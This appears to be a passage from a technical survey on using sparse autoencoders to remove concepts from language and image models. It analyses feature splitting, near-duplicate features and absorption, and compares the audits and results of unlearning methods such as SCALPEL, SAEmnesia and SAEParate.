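$$\Delta h = -\frac{z}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r, \qquad d\cdot\Delta h = -z\,c^2,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between $r$ and $d$. With $c = 0.7$, the feature goes silent when the activation has lost only 49% of its contribution along $d$. Training need not find this particular change, but nothing in the penalty on the feature's activation rewards it for going further.

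Zehavi and colleagues compared edits inside and outside the feature basis by using both to make models forget individual invented authors from TOFU. Subtracting the features of an ordinary SAE could not lower the probability of the targeted answers without substantially harming the model's other abilities. Two weight edits, RMU and Gradient Difference, performed well by comparison. Gradient Difference increases the loss on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set.

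The paper attributes the ordinary SAE's poor result to its reconstruction loss, which rewards the dictionary for capturing whatever varies most. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three main directions of the background activations had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the forget activations after the background directions were removed. Information about a single author contributes so little to reconstruction that the SAE may mix it into broader features.

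SCALPEL trains an SAE with an extra term that makes feature activations similar across rewordings of the facts about one author, and different from those on background text. The five most selective features for an author were then on average 24.5 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 1.9 times for the ordinary SAE. Subtracting them gave results competitive with RMU and Gradient Difference. The extra term should also discourage sharding, because it penalises the low similarity between activations that results when one shard fires on some texts about an author and another fires on the rest. This is only a prediction, since the selectivity scores don't count near-duplicates.

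SCALPEL is still a sparse edit that acts while the model runs, and Zehavi and colleagues point out that it doesn't erase the information from the weights. Its success against RMU shows that well-chosen features can match a weight edit on these outputs, but not which edit leaves more of the concept in the activations.

### Restoring features in an edited vision model

Whether a feature-level audit can judge a weight edit is a separate question. *Suppression or Deletion* used an SAE to examine twelve unlearning methods in a vision transformer that had learned general image features in pretraining and was then trained to sort images into ten classes. One set of experiments removed the bird class from a model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and another removed the gas pump class from a model for Imagenette.

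The researchers first ranked the SAE's features by how well each one identified the class in the original model, and kept the top 20 for birds. Ablating these reduced the original model's accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and hardly affected the other classes. They then paired each feature in the original model with one in the unlearned model, using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching. Finally, they ran each image through both models and replaced the selected features' activations in the unlearned model with

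$$\hat z_j = z_j^{\text{unl}} + 10\,\big(z_j^{\text{orig}} - z_j^{\text{unl}}\big).$$

The decoder converted the result back into an activation, and the unlearned model's remaining layers classified it. If the model recognised birds again, the researchers took this as evidence that unlearning had suppressed the bird features without deleting them.

| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
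|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the other nine classes | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning with random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the class, and that resetting layers deletes it. The retraining result seems the most surprising, because that model never saw a bird during fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to bird features that survived from pretraining, which is plausible because retraining started from the pretrained model. If they are right, retraining on the retain set is not a reliable standard for deletion when the model already learned the concept in pretraining.

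The test is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem, because of what the formula inserts. Suppose a bird feature has an activation of 5 in the original model.

| Activation in the unlearned model | Activation after restoration |
|---|---|
| 0 (the feature has gone) | 50 |
| 4 (the feature is slightly weaker) | 14 |
| 5 (the feature is unchanged) | 5 |

When the feature has disappeared completely, the test supplies all of the signal, at ten times its original strength. It also relies on the original model to recognise the bird. A restored answer shows that the later layers respond to the signal, but not that the unlearned model could still produce the signal itself.

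The later layers may produce the label "bird" without any information about birds. Retraining on the other nine classes teaches the network to keep the "bird" output low on images of those classes, so an activation unlike any of them could be labeled "bird" by elimination. Inserting equally strong features for something else would test this, but the study has no such control.

The formula can also err in the other direction. If unlearning leaves the bird features intact and changes only the layers after them, $z^{\text{orig}}$ equals $z^{\text{unl}}$ and the test inserts nothing. The model still fails on birds, so the researchers would count this as deletion. This would explain the 0% for EU-K if all the layers it resets come after the ones tested. Even if some come earlier, newly initialised later layers might be unable to use the inserted features. A probe on the unlearned model's own activations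 would help distinguish these cases from deletion.

For CF-K, restoration at layer 8 reduced accuracy from 12.2% to 0.1%, so the procedure evidently disturbs the model in ways unrelated to restoring a class. This may be partly because passing the activation through the decoder discards the reconstruction error. Near-duplicates could also cause problems if the pairing relies on similar decoder directions, because it can then easily match A in one model with B in the other, even though the two fire on different images.

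### A model whose contributions are known

The small autoencoders in *Hidden, Not Deleted* allow a more direct check of which tests give the right answer, because the researchers know exactly what each input contributes to the hidden activation. These models contain no SAE, and the main experiments use opposite directions instead of near-duplicates, so they can't show how common these errors are in practice.

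Samanta and colleagues trained the model to stop outputting B while keeping the encoder fixed, so B's contribution to the hidden activation did not change. Across 100 models, the AUROC of the B output fell to 0.505. Restoring only the output's bias raised it to 0.815, which confirms that B was still present in the hidden activation.

They also tried replacing the output's ReLU with an absolute value. This made the output for B much larger, so testing only on inputs containing B would have suggested a recovery. But the output was larger still when only A was present, and the AUROC on a mixture of inputs was 0.159, far worse than chance. A recovery test therefore needs examples without the concept. Restoring bird features would probably pass such a test, but only because the original model has already separated the birds from everything else.

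The result changed when training could also alter the encoder, as most weight edits do. B's contribution shrank from a length of 0.2000 to 0.0023, about 1% of its original strength. Restoring the bias no longer worked, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden activation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, made of decision trees, still reached 0.722, so some signal survived, but adding noise equal to 10% of the activation's original size reduced this AUROC to chance. A typical feature for B, trained on the original activations, would presumably fail to fire at this strength, and a feature-level audit would show complete removal.

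Samanta and colleagues traced most of this weakening to training on the other 15 outputs. When they trained only those outputs, with no loss on B's own, B's contribution still shrank to 0.0025. When they set the input B to zero during the same training, its contribution stayed at 0.2000. B was independent of the other inputs, so its presence in the shared space could only add error to their reconstruction. If $v$ is B's direction in the hidden activation, the added loss is proportional to $v^{\top} H v$, where $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training on those outputs reduces this loss by shrinking $v$.

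Fine-tuning a language model on retain data could have a similar effect, which would weaken near-duplicates along with the main feature because they write in almost the same direction. This argument holds only if the concept is present in the training inputs and useless for predicting anything else. Real concepts are often correlated with material the developer wants to keep, and the same training may then preserve them.

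### When the dictionary no longer fits the model

An SAE learns its encoder directions and thresholds from one model's activations. Ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so the SAE still fits the activations that reach the edited layer. Fine-tuning can change those activations, and an SAE trained before the edit may then represent them inaccurately.

The concept may move to a new direction. Suppose a feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same, its threshold is 4, and the concept has strength 10. If the edit rotates the concept's direction by 70°, the feature receives

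$$10 \cos 70^\circ \approx 3.4$$

and doesn't fire. The concept is still present at full strength, and the later layers may have adapted to read it in its new direction.

An edit can also activate a feature when its concept is absent. RMU pushes activations on forget text towards a random direction. If it adds a vector of length 20 that has a cosine of 0.3 with the encoder direction, the feature's input rises by 6, which is enough to exceed the threshold on its own. An auditor would then conclude that the concept is still present, even though the edit may have removed it.

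TopK SAEs have an additional problem because they keep only the $k$ largest feature activations. If the added vector strongly activates $k$ other features, the concept's feature drops out of the top $k$ even though its own input is unchanged. Its contribution would then move from the listed features into the reconstruction error.

Comparing the reconstruction error before and after the edit takes little compute and can detect some of these changes. If the error on forget text rises sharply, the feature activations there are unreliable. A stable error is less informative, because a rotated concept may activate a different feature. A new SAE trained on the edited model would fit its activations better, but it might lack a feature by chance, since the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialization. Training one SAE on activations from both models would avoid having to match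 two dictionaries.

### Audits of unlearned language models

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to audit a language model after gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to make the forget text less likely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget 20 real people, stopping when it answered no questions about the person correctly or after 200 rounds of training. They then used publicly available SAEs to examine two groups of features, one that tends to fire on the names of people the model knows and one that tends to fire on names it doesn't know.

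Gradient ascent partly suppressed the features for known people but failed to activate those for unknown people. Yamashita and colleagues also converted the activation at the person's name into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 were related to that person. That number hardly changed, yet someone who audited only the features for known people would have concluded that the model had lost part of its knowledge.

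The two measures are compatible. Recognising a name is different from knowing facts about the person, and gradient ascent may have affected recognition more than factual knowledge. Dictionary mismatch could also explain some of the fall in feature activity. It is less likely to explain the stable word count, since a change in the directions the model uses would normally make the words harder to read.

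Yamashita and colleagues' own method fine-tunes the weights to lower the features for known people and raise those for unknown people. The features changed as intended, but this mainly shows that the training worked. The share of related words is a better test because the training didn't target it, and it fell substantially in the middle and later layers. But with a limit on the damage to other knowledge, the model still correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about the people it was trained to forget, down from 81.1%.

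In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited many more models, without using an SAE. The 398 models were publicly available and had been produced by eight unlearning methods on TOFU. For each question that a model no longer answered with the author's name, they checked whether any part of the name was among the ten words its intermediate activations most strongly suggested. They converted activations into words with a linear approximation of the following layers. They scaled the result so that the original model scores 1 and a model trained without the forget set scores 0.

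The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models gave more access to the forgotten names than the model trained without them. Non-sparse edits evidently leave concepts behind too, though this measure doesn't show whether the concepts survive in near-duplicate features. Song and colleagues also recalculated their linear approximation for the edited models, in case unlearning had changed the directions in use, and the results were stable. This supports their measure, but an SAE may be more sensitive to such changes because it has thresholds and many narrow features.

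The median score was 0.00 for NPO and 0.88 for RMU, but scores also varied widely among models trained with the same method and different settings. Of the RMU models that Song and colleagues examined closely, some scored 0.05 and recovered none of their forgotten answers after further fine-tuning on other forgotten authors. Others scored 0.59 and recovered about 70%. RMU therefore can't usefully be classified in general as suppressing or deleting knowledge.

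Models with higher scores before this fine-tuning tended to recover answers in fewer training steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and, less strongly, to recover more of them (0.35). The score was no better than chance at predicting which answers would return.

Song and colleagues then added their own score to the training loss as a penalty. At the highest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. Lee and colleagues' activation-patching score, which the training didn't target, stayed almost the same. The training had lowered the targeted score without removing more of the knowledge. CRISP and the method from Yamashita and colleagues also train weights against an internal measure, the activity of chosen SAE features, so low activity in those features afterwards is poor evidence that the concept has gone.

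## Finding or preventing the whole group of features

A researcher who wants to remove a concept by ablating features can try to find every feature that carries it, or train a new SAE in which fewer features do. Searching lets her keep the existing SAE, but she needs a way to tell when she has found all the features. A new SAE can leave fewer features to find, but it usually requires labels or reconstructs activations less accurately.

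### Starting from decoder similarity

In the running example, a search for features with nearly the same decoder direction as A returns both B and C. It would miss sub-concept features whose directions only partly match A's, and it can return features that are unrelated to the concept in practice, so the results are only candidates.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) paired features from SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, ablated each member of a pair, and compared the effects on the model's output. Up to 70% of the pairs passed the test for having the same effect, but the cosine similarity between their decoder directions did not reliably indicate which ones. Identifying them required running the model's later layers for every ablation, the step that used the most compute.

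These pairs came from different dictionaries, so the result applies only indirectly to near-duplicates within one dictionary. Two features with different ablation effects can also still belong to the same group. Ablating A and ablating B have different effects because the two features fire on different tokens, so removing the concept requires ablating both. A candidate belongs in the group if it fires on tokens where the concept would otherwise survive.

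### Repeating the selection on what survives

The procedure below looks for such features directly. It combines tests from earlier sections and is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Divide the labelled passages into three parts, one for the search, one for deciding when to stop and one for a final test. Each part should cover as many contexts as possible.
2. Train a probe for the concept on the unedited activations.
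3. Take the concept tokens that the probe still detects and score every feature by its mean squared activation on them. Discard features that are too active on the retain set, and add the highest-scoring one to the set $S$.
4. Ablate $S$ and apply the probe again. If it still detects the concept on more than 5% of the concept tokens in the second part, return to step 3.
5. Train a new probe on the edited activations and another on $b + e$, which is what remains when every feature is zero. If the first probe does clearly better, return to step 3 with that probe.
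6. Test $S$ on the third part of the data, and measure the damage that ablating all of $S$ does to the retain set.

Suppose G's 200 concept tokens are spread evenly over the contexts of A, B and C, and the retain filter discards none of the four features. The search then goes as follows.

| Round | Concept tokens still detected | Scores on those tokens | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | A 60, B 30, G 20, C 10 | A |
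| 2 | 400 | B 75, C 25, G 20 | B |
| 3 | 100 | C 100, G 20 | C |

A single ranking with $k = 3$ selected A, B and the unrelated G. Repeating the selection finds A, B and C, because removing the tokens that A and B explain raises C's score and leaves G's unchanged.

The search can still stop too early. If C fired on 40 of the 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the probe would detect the concept on 4% of the tokens after the second round. That is below the 5% limit, so step 4 would end the search with C still in place. Applying the limit to each context separately would prevent this if the researcher knows what the contexts are. Even then, she can't find a feature whose contexts are missing from all three parts of the data.

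Near-duplicate features that fire together cause a different problem. Ablating one can bring the score below the first probe's threshold while the other still writes the concept into the activations. The new probe in step 5 should detect this.

The search can also continue too long. If the concept can still be read from the reconstruction error, a researcher who skips the comparison with $b + e$ would keep removing features until none were left.

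Correlated features are harder to deal with. If G fires on 20% of the concept's tokens and 5% of other tokens, a new probe can use G to predict the concept, and the search will eventually add G to $S$. This may have happened with many of the features removed in the vowel experiment. One remedy is to add a feature only if it also contributes along the original probe's direction, or if ablating it changes the model's behaviour.

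### Learning the group all at once

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses such a direction from the start. It gives each feature a weight $a_j$ between 0 and 1 and trains the weights, with an L1 penalty, to reproduce the probe's score from the weighted contributions $a_j z_j (w \cdot d_j)$. After training, 30 features had weights above 0.5, but the researchers ablated only the top 16 to match the size of the other feature sets in the experiment.

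This method would exclude G, because G's direction adds nothing to the score. It could still lose C. Assume that the fit minimises squared error and that A, B and C each add 8 to the score on their own tokens. Because they fire separately, each weight has its own solution,

$$a_j = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the feature's mean squared contribution over the concept's tokens. This is 38.4 for A, 19.2 for B and 6.4 for C. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights are 0.87, 0.74 and 0.22, so a cut-off of 0.5 leaves C out. The penalty that keeps the list short also removes the rarer members of the group.

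### When a probe sets the number of features

*ESSI* uses probes to decide how many features to remove from SDXL-Turbo. It generates 25 images of each object and uses a segmentation model to mark the patches that contain the object. It then ranks the features by a score like Cywiński and Deja's, using only the marked patches so that the background doesn't affect the ranking. It trains a probe to tell marked from unmarked patches using only the top $k$ features, and chooses the smallest $k$, up to 64, for which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of one that uses all 5,120 features.

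This rule finds enough features to detect the concept, but removing the concept may take many more. Suppose the running example has 1,000 tokens with the concept and 1,000 without. A classifier that uses only A is right on 1,600 of them, or 80%. Adding B brings it to 95%, and the search stops with C still missing. If there were nine times as many tokens without the concept as with it, A alone would reach 96%, and the search would stop before adding B or C.

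The next step, setting the suppression strength, can reveal the mistake. With C missing, the probe on the raw activations would detect the concept above *ESSI*'s 5% limit at every strength, because suppression doesn't change patches where all the selected features are inactive. The search would then fall back on its maximum strength of −50. A researcher could treat this as a sign that the list is incomplete and look for more features instead of keeping the strong clamp.

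*ESSI* compared this selection with a reimplementation of SAeUron on the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas. In the table, one petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations.

| Method | Target no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Computation per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, strength set by a probe | 67.6% | 99.0% | 0.028 petaFLOPs |
| ESSI, strength set by generating images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 30.6 petaFLOPs |
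| SAeUron, number of features and strength set by generating images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250 petaFLOPs |

The paper's main reported saving of about 9,000 times applies to the first row. Reaching 82.7% requires a search over generated images, which reduces the saving to about eightfold. SAeUron does better because it tunes the number of features directly on the model's output, although its search covered the same styles as the test images.

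The results for flowers show that the feature selection, rather than the dictionary, was sometimes at fault. ESSI scored only 0.559 on an average of removal and retention, where leaving the images unchanged scores about 0.5. Two other ways of choosing features from the same SAE scored 0.966, so the dictionary contained features that could be used to remove flowers. One of these methods starts with 64 candidates and repeatedly retrains a classifier, keeping the features with the largest weights. On towers, however, it scored 0.550 and ESSI scored 0.920, so neither ranking is reliably better.

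### Training one feature for each concept

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, try to make the search unnecessary by giving each concept its own feature. They start with an ordinary TopK SAE for Stable Diffusion and use Cywiński and Deja's score to find the best existing feature for each of 70 concepts, the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas. They then continue training with extra loss terms. The concept labels come from the prompts that generated the activations.

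The concept-assignment loss makes the chosen feature fire whenever its concept is present. For one concept it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CA}} = -\log \sigma(v_c), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $v_c$ is the feature's value before TopK decides which features stay active. The loss is 0.69 when $v_c$ is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training raises $v_c$ on every example of the concept.

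If this were done for the running example with A as the chosen feature, the loss would push A to fire on B's and C's tokens as well. If A fired there at 10, any activation of B or C would make the reconstruction too large, so the ordinary reconstruction loss would push B and C towards zero, as would an additional L1 penalty. This argument depends on the three decoder directions being nearly the same. For mathematics, with activations $m + s$ on algebra and $m - s$ on geometry, a single feature can write $m$ but not both $s$ and $-s$. Other features would have to represent the difference, or it would remain as reconstruction error.

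The decorrelation loss is the average correlation between the activations of object features and style features. Reducing it should, for example, stop a cat feature from firing more in cartoons. The loss doesn't compare different objects, so it does nothing to separate cats from dogs, and it doesn't compare two features for the same concept.

With one feature per concept, the only setting left to tune is the suppression strength. Cassano and colleagues count 210 combinations for an ordinary SAE (7 strengths times 30 possible numbers of features) and only 7 for theirs. This smaller search is useful only if one feature is enough, which has to be judged from the removal results. Training is also slower, at 385 milliseconds per step compared with 71. The weight of the supervised loss must be chosen carefully, because the model produced only white images when they raised it from 3 to 10.

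### How much the supervised feature improves removal

Cassano and colleagues report an average of 91.5% on UnlearnCanvas objects, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron. The average combines how often the target disappears with how often a classifier still recognises the other objects and the styles. They obtained the SAeUron figure by running its public code, and Kim and colleagues report a much higher one.

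| Method and source of the figures | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAeUron, Kim and colleagues | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| SAEParate, Kim and colleagues | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

Kim and colleagues also retrained SAeUron from its official code and got an average of 89.4%, close to the figure in their main table. The two versions of SAeUron seem to use different settings, one of which removes more of the target and does more damage. SAEmnesia's advantage shrinks from 9.2 percentage points to 1.5 when it is compared with the version that has the higher figure. SAEmnesia still removes many more targets than that version, but it also damages more of what should remain.

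Removing several objects in succession makes the damage worse. After nine objects, SAEmnesia had removed 92.4% of the targets, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but the classifiers recognised only 60.9% of the content that should have remained. For SAeUron, they recognised 48.4%.

### What a concentrated feature establishes

Cassano and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that each concept is now represented by a single feature. For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, while the other features' scores stayed low. A classifier using only the top feature for each object was nearly as accurate as one using the whole dictionary.

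Both results show that the feature detects its concept well, but not that the rest of the dictionary has lost the concept, which removal requires. Training the classifier on every feature except the assigned one would test this. If the classifier still recognised flowers, ablating the assigned feature would not be enough to remove the concept. This outcome is quite possible because the loss rewards the assigned feature for firing and penalises other features only indirectly.

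The experiment on nudity suggests that suppressing one feature is not always enough. Suppressing a single feature reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found in the generated images from 743 to 47, and suppressing two reduced it to 9. But Cassano and colleagues also changed the multiplier from −49 to −600 when they added the second feature, so stronger suppression may explain some of the further drop. They suggest that the concept was less concentrated because only two training prompts concerned it. SAeUron needed 205 features to reduce the count to 18, so the supervised training still concentrated the concept a great deal.

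Adversarial prompts also test what remains. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the share of images in which the classifier failed to recognise the target fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, a smaller drop than SAeUron's. Chance may explain part of this drop, as it may for SAeUron. Under the weaker Ring-A-Bell attack, the share fell only to 97.0%.

If some of the recovered objects are real, they could have returned in several ways even with a perfectly concentrated feature. The method suppresses the feature only where its activation exceeds its average over a validation set, so an attack could find prompts that produce the object while keeping the activation below that average. The object could also survive in other features or in parts of the image model that the SAE doesn't cover. The attack results can't distinguish between these possibilities, so they show that concentration makes recovery harder, but not that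 the concept is confined to its feature.

### Separating concepts without assigning features

SAEParate, the method of Kim and colleagues, also uses labels but lets a concept occupy several features. For each image, it averages the feature activations over all positions, giving more weight to those that the image model associates with the concept's name. It scales the resulting list to length 1 and calls it $u_i$. For two images $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, the contrastive loss is

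$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07 .$$

The loss is low when $u_i$ is much closer to $u_j$ than to images of other concepts. Suppose $i$ is a cat, and the only other images are another cat and a dog. If both have a similarity of 0.9 to $i$, the loss is 0.69. If the dog's similarity falls to 0.2, the loss is almost zero. Unlike SAEmnesia's decorrelation loss, this loss pushes cats and dogs apart.

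Like the extra term in SCALPEL, the loss should discourage some sharding, such as when feature A fires on cats indoors and feature B on cats outdoors. But if A fires on every cat's ears and B on every cat's tail, all cat images have the same pattern after averaging, so the loss does not penalize the split. A researcher would still need to find both features. Kim and colleagues suppress one to four features per object.

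Kim and colleagues measured overlap between the features selected for different objects and report that it fell to zero, so suppressing one object no longer switches off a feature chosen for another. This measure doesn't show how many features each object occupies, and they acknowledge that their method can still suffer from splitting and absorption. The lack of overlap helps most when concepts are closely related. SAEParate averaged 94.5% on a test that removes a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping other dogs and other cartoons. An adapted version of SAEmnesia averaged 51.6%, partly because it treated each combination as a separate concept and often failed to preserve the object in other styles.

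The separation makes the SAE's reconstruction less accurate. In a smaller experiment, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 17.2% to 21.7%. More of each activation is therefore in the reconstruction error, which ablation doesn't change. The quality of the generated images didn't clearly suffer, because the method keeps this error when it edits the activations.

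### Keeping general features general

Matryoshka SAEs reduce splitting and absorption without labels. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them, they contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If $\hat h_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

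$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat h_{m} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The example of "starts with S" and "short" shows why this works against absorption. The activation on "short" is $p + c$, where $p$ is the direction for the letter and $c$ is the direction for the word. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the letter's feature but not the word's. If the letter's feature stays off, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the feature fires. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about $0.59\lambda$, or 0.059 when $\lambda = 0.1$, which is much less than the extra error of 1. The letter's feature therefore fires on "short" too, and ablating it removes $p$ and leaves $c$.

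The protection is weaker when the general and specific features are both in the smallest dictionary, because together they can reconstruct the activation with either arrangement. The loss does not compare decoder directions, so near-duplicates are still possible among the later features. They are less likely among the first features, where a duplicate uses one of the few places available.

In tests based on the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than other architectures and needed fewer features per letter. They also scored considerably better on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that their performance improves or stays stable as the dictionary grows. This is encouraging because absorption gets worse with size in ordinary SAEs, but the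 same paper reports that Matryoshka training does not fully solve the problem.

Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct activations less accurately. *C²R* (2026) claims the lowest rates of splitting and absorption for its own training method, but it compares the method only with SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately, which excludes Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns an explicit hierarchy of features and performs about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption. These tests all use first letters, which are unusually prone to absorption, so the advantage of these methods may be smaller for other concepts.

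An appendix by Kim and colleagues gives more direct evidence about removal. They trained several SAEs on an eighth of their usual prompts. Replacing the ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, which was trained without labels, raised object removal from 58.1% to 81.2%. Recognition of other objects fell by about one percentage point and recognition of styles by about six. In the same setting, SAEParate, which uses concept labels, reached 95.6% removal. Combining it with the Matryoshka objective gave 93.1%, so the objective didn't improve removal when the concepts had labels.

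### The price of labels

Labeling is easy in these image experiments because the prompt names the object, so Cassano and colleagues could label every activation from 80 prompts per object. For a topic like virology, somebody has to decide which passages count, and the assigned feature isn't trained to fire in contexts the labels leave out. Supervised training thus has the same weakness as a search with a narrow forget set.

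A separate label for every concept may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues removed golden retrievers with just two labels, one for the target and one shared by 13 other breeds, which greatly reduces the labelling needed. The classifier no longer recognised golden retrievers in any image. It still recognised the other breeds in only 77.2% of their images, although this was better than SAeUron's 33.1%.

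A closed list of concepts is a more serious limitation for unlearning, because requests for removal often arrive after training. For a new concept, Cassano and colleagues suggest either retraining the SAE or suppressing whichever existing feature scores highest. When they trained on half of the styles and used the second method to remove the other half, they succeeded in only 53.1% of images, compared with 50.7% for SAeUron, so supervision helped little beyond the labelled concepts. SAEParate reached 72.6% in a similar test, but recognition of the styles it should have preserved was only 68.5%. Cassano and colleagues also expect difficulties with vocabularies of 20,000 concepts or more.

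Similar concepts still interfere with each other. In the final version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs shared their most active feature at 10 denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. The loss had no term to separate them.

### Whether the model itself changes

None of these training methods changes the model the SAE is attached to. Before any edit, the activation $h$ is the same whichever SAE is used, so a probe trained on $h$ will find the concept equally well.

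Still, the dictionary determines which edits are available. Suppose a new dictionary replaces A, B and C with a single feature M that fires at 10 on all 1,000 tokens. If all four decoder directions are identical, ablating M subtracts the same vector on every token as ablating A, B and C together. The new dictionary makes the group easier to find, but finding and ablating all three old features would have had the same effect. With absorption, a new dictionary can allow an ablation that the old one didn't, if it separates $p$ from $c$.

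A dictionary with less feature splitting can also make removal look more complete than it is. Suppose the old features A, B and C together reconstructed all of the concept, while M reconstructs only 80% of it and the rest is left in the reconstruction error. M could have a perfect detection score and no near-duplicates, yet ablating it would leave a fifth of the concept on every token. To compare two dictionaries fairly, a researcher would ablate the concept with each one and train new probes on each set of edited activations, without using either dictionary to judge the result.
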